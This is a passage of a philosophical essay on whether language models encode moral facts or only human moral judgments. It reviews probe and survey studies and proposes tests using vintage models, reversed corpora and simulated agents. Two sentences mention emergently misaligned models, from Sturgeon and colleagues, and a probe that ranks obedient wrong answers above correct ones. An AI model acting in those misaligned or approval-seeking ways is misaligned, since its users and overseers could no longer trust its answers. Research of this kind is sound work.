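Researchers looking for a moral representation need examples that someone has labelled. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and say that evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. So we need to know whose judgments each study used as labels, and whether those labels were about right and wrong.

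### Survey answers and a direction in BERT

The direction that Schramowski, Turan and colleagues found in BERT, in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, came from a short procedure:

1. They chose verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help", and put each one into questions such as "Should I lie?"
2. They used a version of BERT to turn the questions into vectors, and averaged the vectors for each verb.
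3. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction, m, accounted for about 26% of the variation.
4. They scored any other phrase by projecting its vector u onto that direction, so that score(u) = u · m, and rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1.

To check the scores, the researchers put 117 yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I steal money?", to 29 students and then to 234 crowdworkers from various countries. The human score for each question ranged from −1 if everyone answered no to 1 if everyone answered yes. BERT's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' and 0.79 with the crowdworkers'. Using the direction to pick the more acceptable of two similar statements also gave the right answer for 84% of 966 pairs from an existing dataset of commonsense morality.

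The procedure uses no moral labels, but Schramowski and colleagues took the verbs from earlier work that had already sorted actions into positive, neutral and negative. With randomly chosen verbs, the correlation with people's answers was moderate at best.

Some of the individual scores are more revealing than the correlations:

| Action | BERT | Students | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
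| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The two surveys sampled the judgment function g for two communities, students and crowdworkers. The groups disagreed about guns and meat, so BERT had no single human answer to match on those topics. A vegetarian might think BERT's score for meat was right and both groups were too lenient. That score would still count as an error in the study, because the study's only standard is people's answers. But BERT's other outputs suggest the score was more likely noise than moral insight. When the researchers had BERT complete a sentence saying what kind of behaviour an action is, its top word was "dangerous" for both eating meat and helping old people.

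### Whether Delphi described judgments or issued them

Delphi's developers trained it directly on moral verdicts, whereas BERT was trained only on text. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), by Jiang and colleagues, describes the training set as 1.7 million "descriptive judgments" about everyday situations. The set combines four existing datasets on social norms, commonsense morality, short moral stories and social prejudice. Crowdworkers had supplied the judgments, and Delphi's developers used them unchanged.

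The developers called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right, and denied that it was a normative system, which would say what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to their paper, argues that the approach "conflates descriptive and normative ethics". The critics point out that the developers then used Delphi to judge new situations, and that the last of the four stages the developers list for a machine ethics system is "Judge". They also note that we should expect a description of people's views to include conflicting judgments, whereas a system that tells us what to do can't give conflicting answers.

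The critics seem right about this, because the judgment function g needs a community as well as a situation, and Delphi takes only the situation. Suppose 60 of 100 raters think it is rude to leave a party without saying goodbye. A descriptive model should report that 60% of these raters would object. A system that answers "it's rude" leaves out the raters, so its output looks like an output of the moral function f, although it comes entirely from g. The missing community can still be partly inferred. According to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi's principles matched liberal Western views, which put autonomy above community and divinity.

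### Directions for different moral concerns

Two papers from 2026 examine the internals of newer models using Moral Foundations Theory. This psychological theory holds that people's moral judgments draw on distinct concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took short scenarios that psychologists had written to illustrate each moral foundation, such as care, used gpt-5-mini to expand the set to about 200 per foundation, and had people check the result. To find a direction for care, they took the average activation over the care scenarios and subtracted the average over a contrasting set, such as scenarios about other foundations or breaches of ordinary convention.

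Yu and colleagues then tested each direction on Reddit posts that people had labelled with the foundation each post expressed. The standardised Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of scores would have to move to match another, in units of their spread. In the seven models that had only been pretrained, the distance between posts about a foundation and other posts ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. All 35 combinations of model and foundation showed some separation, but the weakest were only slightly better than chance. The paper also reported the best layer for each combination, and choosing the best of many layers can raise a score by luck, as Gröger and colleagues found for measures of convergence. These results support the claim that the models encode the foundations, but give little support to the claim that their encoding is "isomorphic to human judgment".

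They also added the directions to the models' activations and had the models fill in a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount of the direction added. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the directions affect the models' outputs. But the questionnaire measures what a respondent cares about, so a change in the answers cannot show whether the new concerns are correct.

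The labels in this study record which moral concern a post expresses, not whether the post is morally right. A post defending a planter's authority over his slaves could get the same "authority" label as one defending a teacher's authority over a class. The study therefore measured how models sort moral talk by theme.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied three OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated pairs of sentences from handwritten examples, one with moral content and one neutral but otherwise similar. For each of six moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 pairs to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones. In the smallest model, every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, though each was tested on at most 16 sentences.

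The six moral probe directions had an average cosine of 0.26, where 1 would mean that they all pointed the same way. Six non-moral probes, for properties such as tense and grammaticality, averaged only 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something that the others lack, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not testing whether it is moral content or just emotional charge. There was also no sign that the foundations divide into the two groups that the theory predicts, one protecting individuals and the other binding groups together. However, with only six foundations, the test could not have reached the usual level of significance.

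A probe of this kind would presumably put "Slavery is wrong" and "Slavery is right" on the same side, because it detects whether a sentence is about morality. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence for f or for g. The labels also came from Claude, which learned moral language from text much like the text OLMo learned from, so a probe on OLMo might recover them because the two models have similar associations. Reblitz-Richardson partly addresses this problem by repeating the analysis with 30 scenarios that people had written and classified. The resulting directions agreed weakly with the originals for every foundation, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.21.

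In a second experiment, the probes separated dilemmas, such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, from neutral sentences. About 12% of a typical dilemma direction lay in the plane of the two foundations in conflict, compared with about 4% for unrelated foundations, and both foundations contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension in a dilemma rather than a judgment that resolves it. But the probes' task never involved a verdict, so the experiment gives little reason to think the model doesn't represent such a judgment.

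### How judgments change with context

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compares models with people on both their moral judgments and how those judgments change. Each dilemma offers a choice between following and breaking one of the philosopher Bernard Gert's moral rules, such as "Do not kill". A "violation" is the action that breaks the rule, whether or not it is wrong. In one dilemma, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them.

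They used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each of 302 dilemmas. One spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, one describes the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaces strangers with family. The effect of a variation v on a dilemma x is the change in the probability p that a model chooses the violation:

shift = p(v(x)) − p(x)

Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, most by 5 to 15 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted most when the victims were relatives (12 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8 points), whereas spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models. Models that agreed more with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift more like them. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with the survey on 13 of the 20 originals and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B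 on only 7, but OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's in two of the three kinds of variation. These comparisons are rough because they rest on only 20 dilemmas.

The models' answers therefore match g imperfectly, and they don't look like f either. Sauter and Schirmer told GPT-4o to keep the outcomes fixed, so a description of terrified screams adds feeling without changing the consequences, and f should usually give the same answer with or without it. A realist could reply that the screams tell the model something about how much the victims are suffering. Replacing strangers with relatives does change the situation, and philosophers disagree about whether it should change the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer call how far context sensitivity is desirable an "open normative question", and show that they can increase or decrease that sensitivity in one model by changing its activations.

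### What a score against human labels can show

| Study | Source of labels | What it showed | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | Yes-or-no answers from students and crowdworkers | A direction in BERT correlates with the answers | g, for those respondents |
| *Can Machines Learn Morality?* | Crowdworkers' verdicts from four datasets | A model trained on the verdicts can judge new situations | g |
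| Yu and colleagues | Psychologists' scenarios, expanded by a model; people's labels on Reddit posts | Directions separate moral themes and affect answers | g, for which concerns people recognise |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Sentences that Claude wrote and sorted | Probes detect moral content | Neither |
| Sauter and Schirmer | Gert's rules; a survey of 132 people | Context changes models' answers differently from people's | Imperfect g |

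None of the studies supports the view that models represent moral facts rather than human moral practice, because they score probes against human labels. Suppose raters label 1,000 acts and depart from the moral facts on 80 of them. A probe that tracked the raters' judgments perfectly would score 100%, and a probe that tracked the moral facts perfectly would score 92%. If we remove the 80 acts, both score 100%. So a probe that tracks the moral facts can never outscore one that tracks the raters' judgments.

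Real probes also make random mistakes, which makes f and g harder to tell apart. If the f probe gets 10% of cases wrong at random, it agrees with the raters on 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 83.6% of them. A g probe with 16% random mistakes would score 84%. An accuracy like BERT's 84% on sentence pairs therefore doesn't rule out f, but is no reason to prefer it.

A model could still reveal f by departing from the labels only where the raters were wrong. But we would have to know where they were wrong to notice the pattern.

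### Easy cases

A realist can reply that human labels are good evidence about f in easy cases. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to torture someone for fun, and if there are moral facts, this is surely one of them. A label isn't unreliable just because a person wrote it. Likewise, we trust people's answers to 2 + 2.

The reply is correct but incomplete. If the labels are right, a probe that matches them carries information about f, and a model that scored torture above kindness would be a poor candidate for representing moral facts. But f and g give the same answer in easy cases, so the probe is just as likely to match the labels whether the model represents f or g. Christiano and colleagues' two reporters had the same problem, because both answered correctly in every case that people could check.

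"Easy" also tends to mean that the raters agree, and agreement isn't always a sign of truth. Planters in colonial Virginia would have counted buying a slave as an easy case. Researchers often select for agreement. Yu and colleagues kept only Reddit posts with a single, high-confidence label, and Schramowski's team built its direction from verbs whose moral standing was already clear. This reduces noise, but it removes many of the cases in which a community might be wrong.

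The realist could accept all this and hope that a model which gets the easy cases right will extend the same principle to hard ones. That may happen, but the model's success on easy cases doesn't establish whether that principle is f or the raters' habits.

### Right answers for the right reasons

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities call for evaluations that test a model's reasons as well as its verdicts. They use the distinction between moral performance and moral competence described earlier.

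Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, explained three obstacles to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site:

- Models have seen most existing moral tests, along with commentary on the answers, so a good score may reflect memory.
- Small changes in format can change the verdict. In one case, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or called for a brief open reply.
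- Moral verdicts depend on many factors, and a test must separate the relevant ones from the rest. Lying to a spouse is usually more acceptable when it protects a surprise party, but not when it happens on a Monday.

The team therefore proposes unfamiliar cases that look like familiar ones. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* describes a father who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case resembles incest, but different moral considerations apply, so a model that condemns it as incest may be reacting to words it associates with taboos. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but says future ones might be.

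These tests would be an improvement, since a model that passed them would be doing more than repeating verdicts, but someone would still have to say which considerations are relevant. Nobody thinks it matters morally whether an act takes place on a Monday, but Virginia's planters thought that race mattered, and a model that ignored it would have scored worse on a test they had written. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which also leaves open whose principles count. The *Nature* team recognises part of this difficulty and suggests that, because norms vary between cultures, we may need a global effort to develop evaluations for each culture. Such evaluations would test for g more accurately in each community.

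### From matching people to moral knowledge

Several of these papers describe their results carefully in one place and more ambitiously in another. Schramowski and colleagues write that language models offer no view on what is "actually right or wrong", but in their conclusion they refer to a model's "retained moral knowledge". They also describe the direction in BERT as "pointing in the correct direction". The Delphi paper calls its collection of descriptive judgments a "knowledge repository of ethics and norms". Reblitz-Richardson traces the structure found in a model to "corpus statistics" but uses "moral knowledge" in the paper's title.

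In machine learning, "knowledge" often means information that researchers can extract from a model, and in that sense phrases like "moral knowledge" are harmless. But in ordinary use, we can only know what is true. Ptolemaic astronomers believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, but they didn't know it. A reader who sees "moral knowledge" in a paper's title could easily conclude that the model is right about morality, when the experiment showed only that it matched a survey or recognised a topic. May makes a similar complaint about claims of "moral expertise" in AI, which he says presume "a capacity that we don't have tests for".

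### Truth probes on moral claims

A truth probe trained only on nonmoral statements seems to avoid the problem of moral labels, because nobody has to label a moral claim to train it. We could train it on statements about cities and planets, then check whether it classifies "Slavery is wrong" as true.

The historical-persona study by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe on models with emergent misalignment to score statements that either denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people who committed them. Denying an atrocity is a factual error and endorsing its perpetrators is a moral one, so the combined result doesn't show how the probe treats moral claims on their own.

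Suppose a purely moral version gave "Slavery is wrong" a score of 0.95 and "Slavery is acceptable" 0.05. A realist might say that the model represents the first as true in the same way as "Paris is in France." An expressivist could also accept the result, since people say "it's true that slavery is wrong" and use moral sentences in arguments as they do factual ones. Training on their writing could lead a model to encode the two kinds of sentence alike.

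The score might also reflect obedience or approval rather than truth. When von Klinski and colleagues set up cases where obeying meant giving the wrong answer, a probe trained on facts ranked wrong answers above right ones almost every time. Developers train assistants to give moral answers that raters approve of, so a high score for "Slavery is wrong" could partly reflect that approval. Different raters might well lead to a different score, even though they would not change whether slavery is wrong.

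## Tests that might tell moral practice from moral facts

Scoring a probe against human labels cannot show whether it has found the moral function f or the judgment function g, and more labels of the same kind would not help. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. Two hypotheses are identifiable from some kind of data if enough of that data would tell them apart. They are not identifiable if they give every possible dataset D the same probability:

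P(D | H_f) = P(D | H_g)

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely on the first than on the second. If both hypotheses always make the data equally likely, even a billion labelled acts should leave us as undecided as before. A useful test therefore has to produce data that the two hypotheses predict differently.

### Three judges and no answer key

Statisticians can sometimes infer correct answers without knowing any of them in advance. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for medical records, where several clinicians may record different answers about the same patient. It estimates the clinicians' error rates and the probable correct answers together, using only the pattern of agreement.

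We can work a simple case by hand. Three judges, A, B and C, each rate 1,000 acts as wrong or not wrong. A and B agree on 74% of the acts, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Assume that the two answers are equally likely, that each judge is as accurate on one answer as on the other, and that they make their mistakes independently. If A is right with probability p and B with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are mistaken, so their agreement rate is

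a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Let x, y and z stand for "twice the accuracy, minus one" for A, B and C. The three agreement rates then give

xy = 0.48, xz = 0.32, yz = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives x² = 0.64. So x is 0.8, y is 0.6 and z is 0.4, and the judges' accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

Without being given any correct answers, the calculation estimates that A matches the hidden answer on about nine acts in ten. It doesn't use the assumption that the hidden answer is the truth, so it would work for anything that the judges report with independent mistakes. Suppose all three grew up in one moral tradition, and A reproduces its verdicts 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%. They would agree with one another exactly as often as before. If the tradition is wrong about a quarter of the acts, and the judges' lapses are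 independent of its errors, A is right about 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of them, B about 65% and C about 60%, but their ratings would look the same if the tradition were never wrong.

The values −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 for x, y and z also fit, because the product of each pair is unchanged. But the judges are then right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and every hidden answer flips. To rule this out, we have to assume that the judges are right more often than not. That assumption is reasonable for clinicians, but it would have been false of Virginia's planters on slavery.

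With four judges, we can test the assumption of a single hidden answer, because there are six agreement rates but only four accuracies to explain them. Suppose a fourth judge, D, is right 60% of the time. If we transform the agreement rates as before, the product for the pairs AB and CD is 0.0384, and so is the product for AC and BD, and for AD and BC. If A and B also shared a second tradition, they would agree more often than their accuracies predict, and the products would differ. We would learn that the ratings have more than one common factor, but not whether either factor was the truth.

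In 1986 the anthropologists A. Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder used almost the same mathematics in cultural consensus theory, a way to infer a community's answers to questions, such as which illnesses are contagious, from how often informants agree. It also gives each informant a "competence" score, which for true-or-false questions is the same quantity as x, y and z. Here the hidden answer is, by definition, what people in the culture believe, so if they think a harmless rash is contagious, a doctor who denies it gets a lower score.

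We could therefore interpret the same ratings as evidence of moral truth or of local custom, depending on what we took the judges to be reporting. The compact core sought in the factoring argument is ambiguous in the same way. Using converged models as judges makes the problem worse, because they learned from overlapping text. Ten models that each reproduced one tradition with 95% accuracy would agree pairwise 90.5% of the time, and the method would rate each 95% accurate however bad the tradition was.

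### Models trained on text from before a reform

Another test is to train a model only on text from before a moral reform, then check whether anything inside it already marks the old practice as wrong.

Several groups have recently trained models of this kind, which some call vintage models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a similar model trained on Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one trained on classical Chinese.

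Training from scratch matters because later knowledge is hard to remove. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove a modern model's hindsight, and that fine-tuning does not solve the problem. Their Ranke-4B models have knowledge cut-offs between 1913 and 1946.

The nearest thing to a moral test is in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly of how people today react to such a model. The researchers took twelve questions from old opinion surveys, on subjects including married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty and interracial marriage. They rewrote each as an unfinished sentence with no moral words, and had talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, complete it many times.

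The two models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve subjects. In Talkie's answers, spanking a badly behaved child was justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse", and interracial marriage was "unsuccessful". Its verdicts on these subjects look like those of its period and show no sign of anticipating later opinion.

The evidence is weaker than the result of ten out of twelve suggests. Yakura and colleagues chose some of the questions because opinion on them had changed greatly. In 94 of 300 trial runs, GPT-5.5 commented on the question without taking a position, so the researchers restricted it to two options. On the eight questions from Gallup polls, talkie matched the majority in the oldest available poll five times, and random guessing would do at least as well 36% of the time. Those polls also date from after the model's cut-off, so the researchers treat the match as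 evidence about the model's voice, not as a test against the opinion of its own era. They also recorded only what the models wrote, so they could have missed an internal state that marked a practice as wrong while the model predicted that a writer of the time would defend it.

One observation from the talkie experiment is more encouraging for realists. People who chatted with talkie often noticed that it endorsed equality in general but contradicted this in its verdicts on particular groups. The model had therefore learned the premises of later reforms from its training text. But training didn't require it to draw the conclusion, because most of the writers hadn't drawn it either.

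### Why a success would be hard to interpret

If a vintage model marked an accepted practice as wrong, the reason might be that it had been trained on later text. Talkie's developers filtered its corpus with a classifier designed to catch anachronisms, but the finished model still showed knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Text that mentions the United Nations could easily mention human rights. Modern values can also enter after pretraining. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies when they taught it to follow instructions, and they accept that this makes its behaviour anachronistic. A test should therefore use the version that has only been pretrained.

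The cut-off date doesn't give the model a single point of view either. *Lüshi-1840* tested its model on histories compiled after 1840, and measured how much harder each year's events were for it to predict than for a modern model. The difference grew gradually, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles that supplied most of the text for that period stop in 1820. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. The copies overwhelmingly described themselves as male, and many said they lived in London. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to answer as, say, an Indian historian of the 1920s, warns that modelling texts may not produce a model of the minds that wrote them.

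If a test of f finds condemnation inside the model, it could come from a minority in the corpus. Quakers were condemning slavery well before 1780, so a model trained only on text from before that year could learn the verdict from them.

The model could also have extended a trend. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used word use to infer how moral sentiment towards slavery and democracy changed over centuries. Leach et al. (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals, and the environment*, also found a long-term trend in moral sentiment. If the share of writers who condemn a practice rises from 10% to 20% to 30% over three decades, anyone can forecast 40% for the next decade without knowing whether the practice is wrong.

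*ProgressGym* (2024) turned this kind of forecasting into a benchmark, including the task of anticipating moral progress. It covers nine centuries of text, but it made its historical models by tuning existing models on each century's writing, so they may retain modern knowledge. Calling the changes progress also assumes that later opinion is better. If we judge every century by our own views, ours will get a perfect score. A planter in 1780 who did the same would have counted Virginia's slave codes as improvements.

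A better version, still only a proposal, would use practices that showed no trend before the cut-off and would include changes for the worse. For example, southern US states began passing laws in the 1880s that separated black and white railway passengers. A model with an 1880 cut-off that forecast segregation as readily as votes for women would have learned how opinion and power shift. It would be more interesting if the model forecast that segregation would spread and also labelled it wrong. But counting that label as a success would rely on our own judgment that segregation is wrong.

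Some of the groundwork for a series of tests exists. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists StoriesLM, a family of 125 models trained on an expanding sequence of historical text, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Railton's account of reform implies that information about whose interests a society discounts should improve forecasts of later opinion beyond what current opinion alone predicts. Researchers could use models like these to check this without judging any practice.

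### Removing or reversing the verdicts

Researchers could remove or reverse the moral verdicts in a corpus instead of cutting it off at a date. The designs in this part are proposals, with no results to report.

Moral verdicts would be hard to filter out of training data. Words such as "murder" and "cheat" both describe an act and condemn it, while apologies and prison sentences convey verdicts without using moral words. Talkie's developers couldn't keep out all the facts about the 1930s, and those are easier to recognise than opinions. If a model trained on the filtered text still had a direction separating condemned acts from accepted ones, that direction would probably follow injury, fear and loss. A naturalist who thinks wrongness is needless suffering would say the model had found wrongness without being told about it. A sceptic would say the model had found what our verdicts respond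 to, and that we called the direction moral only because we used our own list of condemned acts to find it.

Reversal offers a clearer comparison with ordinary facts. If researchers changed every statement about arsenic in a corpus to say that it is harmless, but left the inquest reports alone, a good model would learn to write that arsenic is harmless. It would also have to encode that arsenic is poisonous, because people in the reports still die after swallowing it.

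We could also reverse every verdict on theft in the same way, so that writers praise it, and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The direction that drives the model's moral verdicts would almost certainly reverse too, since training rewards the model for matching the text. A follower of Railton would say that the victims' resentment and the failure of businesses where everyone steals play the part of the inquests, and would expect the model to keep a second variable that still groups theft with fraud and exploitation. Harman would expect the model to encode the losses and the anger separately, with no need for a variable that combines them.

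If a moral variable survived the removal of moral language from the training text, that would not settle the matter, because moral practice includes what people do as well as what they say. A shopkeeper who chases a thief down the street expresses a moral judgment. Researchers would have to remove descriptions of such reactions too, and it is unclear how much text about people would be left.

They would also need to identify the same variable in two separately trained models. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, compared features across models and found that matching the overall distributions was not enough to show which item in one model corresponded to which in the other. When the method was also given the correct pairing for 1% of the data, it recovered the rest. In the reversal test, the pairs could be descriptions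 of rivers and furniture, so this step would introduce no moral verdicts. Reusing a direction found in the original model would be riskier. Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment turned the truth direction in Llama 3.3 70B, leaving its cosine with the original at about 0.58.

### Agents trained without human text

Researchers could also remove human testimony entirely by training agents through trial and error in a simulated world, without any text written by people. An earlier proposal raised the question of whether an artificial scientist would discover that pain is bad. In the simulated world, researchers would look for internal states that rise when one agent cheats or injures another, and that lead the other agents to punish the offender.

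The results would depend heavily on the world the researchers built. Suppose an agent can pay a cost c to give another agent a benefit b, and the two will meet again with probability w. Helping only those who help in return is stable when

w > c / b

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, it is stable when the chance of another meeting is above one in three. Agents with a 90% chance of meeting again could therefore learn to return favours and punish cheats, while agents with a 20% chance would learn to cheat. Neither outcome shows which behaviour is right, and the researchers chose the payoffs and the chance of meeting again. This is a small-scale version of Street's adaptive link account, since the agents come to value what benefits them.

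If agents from very different worlds came to condemn the same acts, even in worlds where doing so brought no advantage, that would be some evidence for realism, because Street's account gives no reason to expect it. But if the agents had no language, we would have to decide that one of their internal states corresponds to "wrong" and not to "dangerous" or "annoying". We would do this by looking at how they react to situations we had already judged, so the test would still depend on human verdicts.

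### A variable that departs from every community

A model might contain a variable that predicts moral verdicts fairly well but differs from each community's judgments on some acts. In those cases, the variable could be tracking the moral facts while the community is mistaken.

Finding that a model represents a set of verdicts different from the common ones would mean little on its own, because there are so many such sets. For 1,000 acts, about 10^85 sets differ from the common verdicts on exactly 50. Requiring consistency would not reduce the number by much, for the reasons Farquhar and colleagues gave about truth. To be taken seriously, a set would need other support, such as being simple, affecting the model's predictions, or appearing in models that learned from different text.

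Talkie makes the last of these easier to check because its developers also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on recent web pages. Researchers could look for a variable in talkie that departs from the verdicts of its period, and one in the twin that departs from today's, and see whether they depart on the same acts. If each departed at random on 50 of 1,000 acts, we would expect an overlap of about 2.5, so an overlap of 30 would need an explanation.

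Moral facts are one possible explanation for the overlap. But the two eras may also share a bias, such as indifference to animals, and both models might have learned a variable that corrects for it from the same minority of writers. The overlap could also reflect what people in either era would conclude if they thought longer about principles they already held. On idealising theories, that would be enough to make it f, while on a realist theory it would only be a better-informed opinion.

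Prompting is a simpler way to look for departures from human moral practice. *token and taboo* describes a prompt that tests whether current models can identify taboos that might be worth questioning. Its author gives the example of America in 1850, when it was taboo to say that there was nothing wrong with interracial relationships. He worries that training models to be harmless by current norms may stop them from questioning those norms. A model that passed the test would be useful for moral reasoning, but it might have learned its list of taboos from the many writers who already attack them.

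### Changing the variable

If researchers had a candidate variable, V, they could change its value and see which of the model's predictions changed. They could give the model the letter in which a planter describes buying a family, replace V's reading with the higher one it has for a letter about a murder, and let the model continue. Researchers have already altered directions for moral themes and changed models' questionnaire answers. This test would compare several kinds of prediction:

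| What changes when V goes up | What V probably encodes |
|---|---|
| The planter expresses remorse and his neighbours condemn him | That people judge the act wrong |
| The family is more likely to run away, and later generations to abolish slavery, but the planter feels no remorse | Something close to Railton's injustice |
| Only the assistant's own verdict, when a user asks for it | What raters approved of during later training |
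| Nothing | Nothing that the model uses for these predictions |

Inside a model, we can change V and leave the rest of the letter alone. We can't do this in the world, because moral status cannot change while all the natural facts stay the same. But the model has never processed the altered combination before, so its predictions may become erratic for reasons unrelated to V.

The result in the second row would be the best evidence for the naturalist, because it would show the model using something other than current opinion to predict what happens next. It would still leave open whether wrongness consists in discounting people's interests.

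### What each result would mean

The table shows how each position could interpret a positive or negative result. "Practice only" is the view that follows Harman, and "anti-realism" covers views that there is nothing beyond human practice to represent.

| Test and result | Practice only | Naturalist realism | Non-naturalist realism | Anti-realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut-off model:** marks a practice as wrong before the reform | It extended a trend or copied a minority | Expected if the practice harmed people's interests | It may have reasoned from premises in the text | It anticipated later attitudes |
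| Does not | Expected | Mild evidence against, if the model is good enough | Little bearing, as training doesn't reward such reasoning | Expected |
| **Reversed verdicts:** a variable still groups the same acts | It tracks harm, or reactions left in the text | Strong support | The model encodes the facts that morality depends on | Harm is not wrongness unless someone disapproves |
| Every moral variable reverses | Expected | Evidence against | Little bearing, as the premises were reversed too | Expected |
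| **Agents without text:** very different worlds produce the same norms | Cooperation pays more widely than we thought | Support for a natural cluster of goods | Support, if the agents can reason | Shared attitudes are still only attitudes |
| Norms follow the rewards | Expected | What is right may vary with needs | The agents could not respond to reasons | Fits Street's account |
| **Departing variable:** separate models depart on the same acts | The corpora share a bias or a minority | A candidate for f, to check against human welfare | A candidate for f, to check by argument | Perhaps idealised judgment; for error theorists, a shared mistake |
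| They do not | Expected | Mild evidence against | Little bearing | Reflection may have no single endpoint |
| **Intervention:** changes predicted unrest and reform, but not current verdicts | The model separates harm from blame | Strong support | No bearing, as moral facts cause nothing | No bearing |
| Changes only predicted verdicts | Strong support | Evidence against | No bearing | Expected |

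### Which tests need an answer key

For two of these tests, we need a prior standard of moral truth to read a positive result as evidence that a state tracks f. We would have to know which acts are wrong before we could say that a vintage model was right about segregation, or that a departing variable had corrected a community's mistake.

The reversal test and the intervention don't need a standard, since they ask whether a state depends on verdicts and what the model uses it for. The agents need one only when we match their states to our moral words. These tests can shift our credence in a claim about models, such as the claim that they encode how far a society discounts people's interests. Suppose we begin with 30% credence in that claim. We think that the intervention has a 60% chance of a positive result if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false, perhaps because the method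 is unreliable. A positive result should raise our credence to

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

and a negative one should lower it to about 18%. These figures are invented, but they show that a test can be worth running even if it can't prove anything.

How much this should change someone's view of moral facts depends on what they already believe. Someone who is confident that injustice consists in discounting people's interests should become nearly as confident that models represent injustice, but people who reject that definition have learned only about prediction and politics.

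If moral facts cause nothing, people would write the same text whether or not there were any, as in Hare's two worlds, so none of these tests could distinguish the two hypotheses. A non-naturalist could avoid this problem by claiming that good reasoners tend to find moral truths, as Parfit hoped they would. Agreement between agents from very different worlds would then be more likely if there were moral facts. But it would be evidence for moral facts only to the extent that the agents had reached their verdicts by reasoning, rather than getting them from their rewards or training text.
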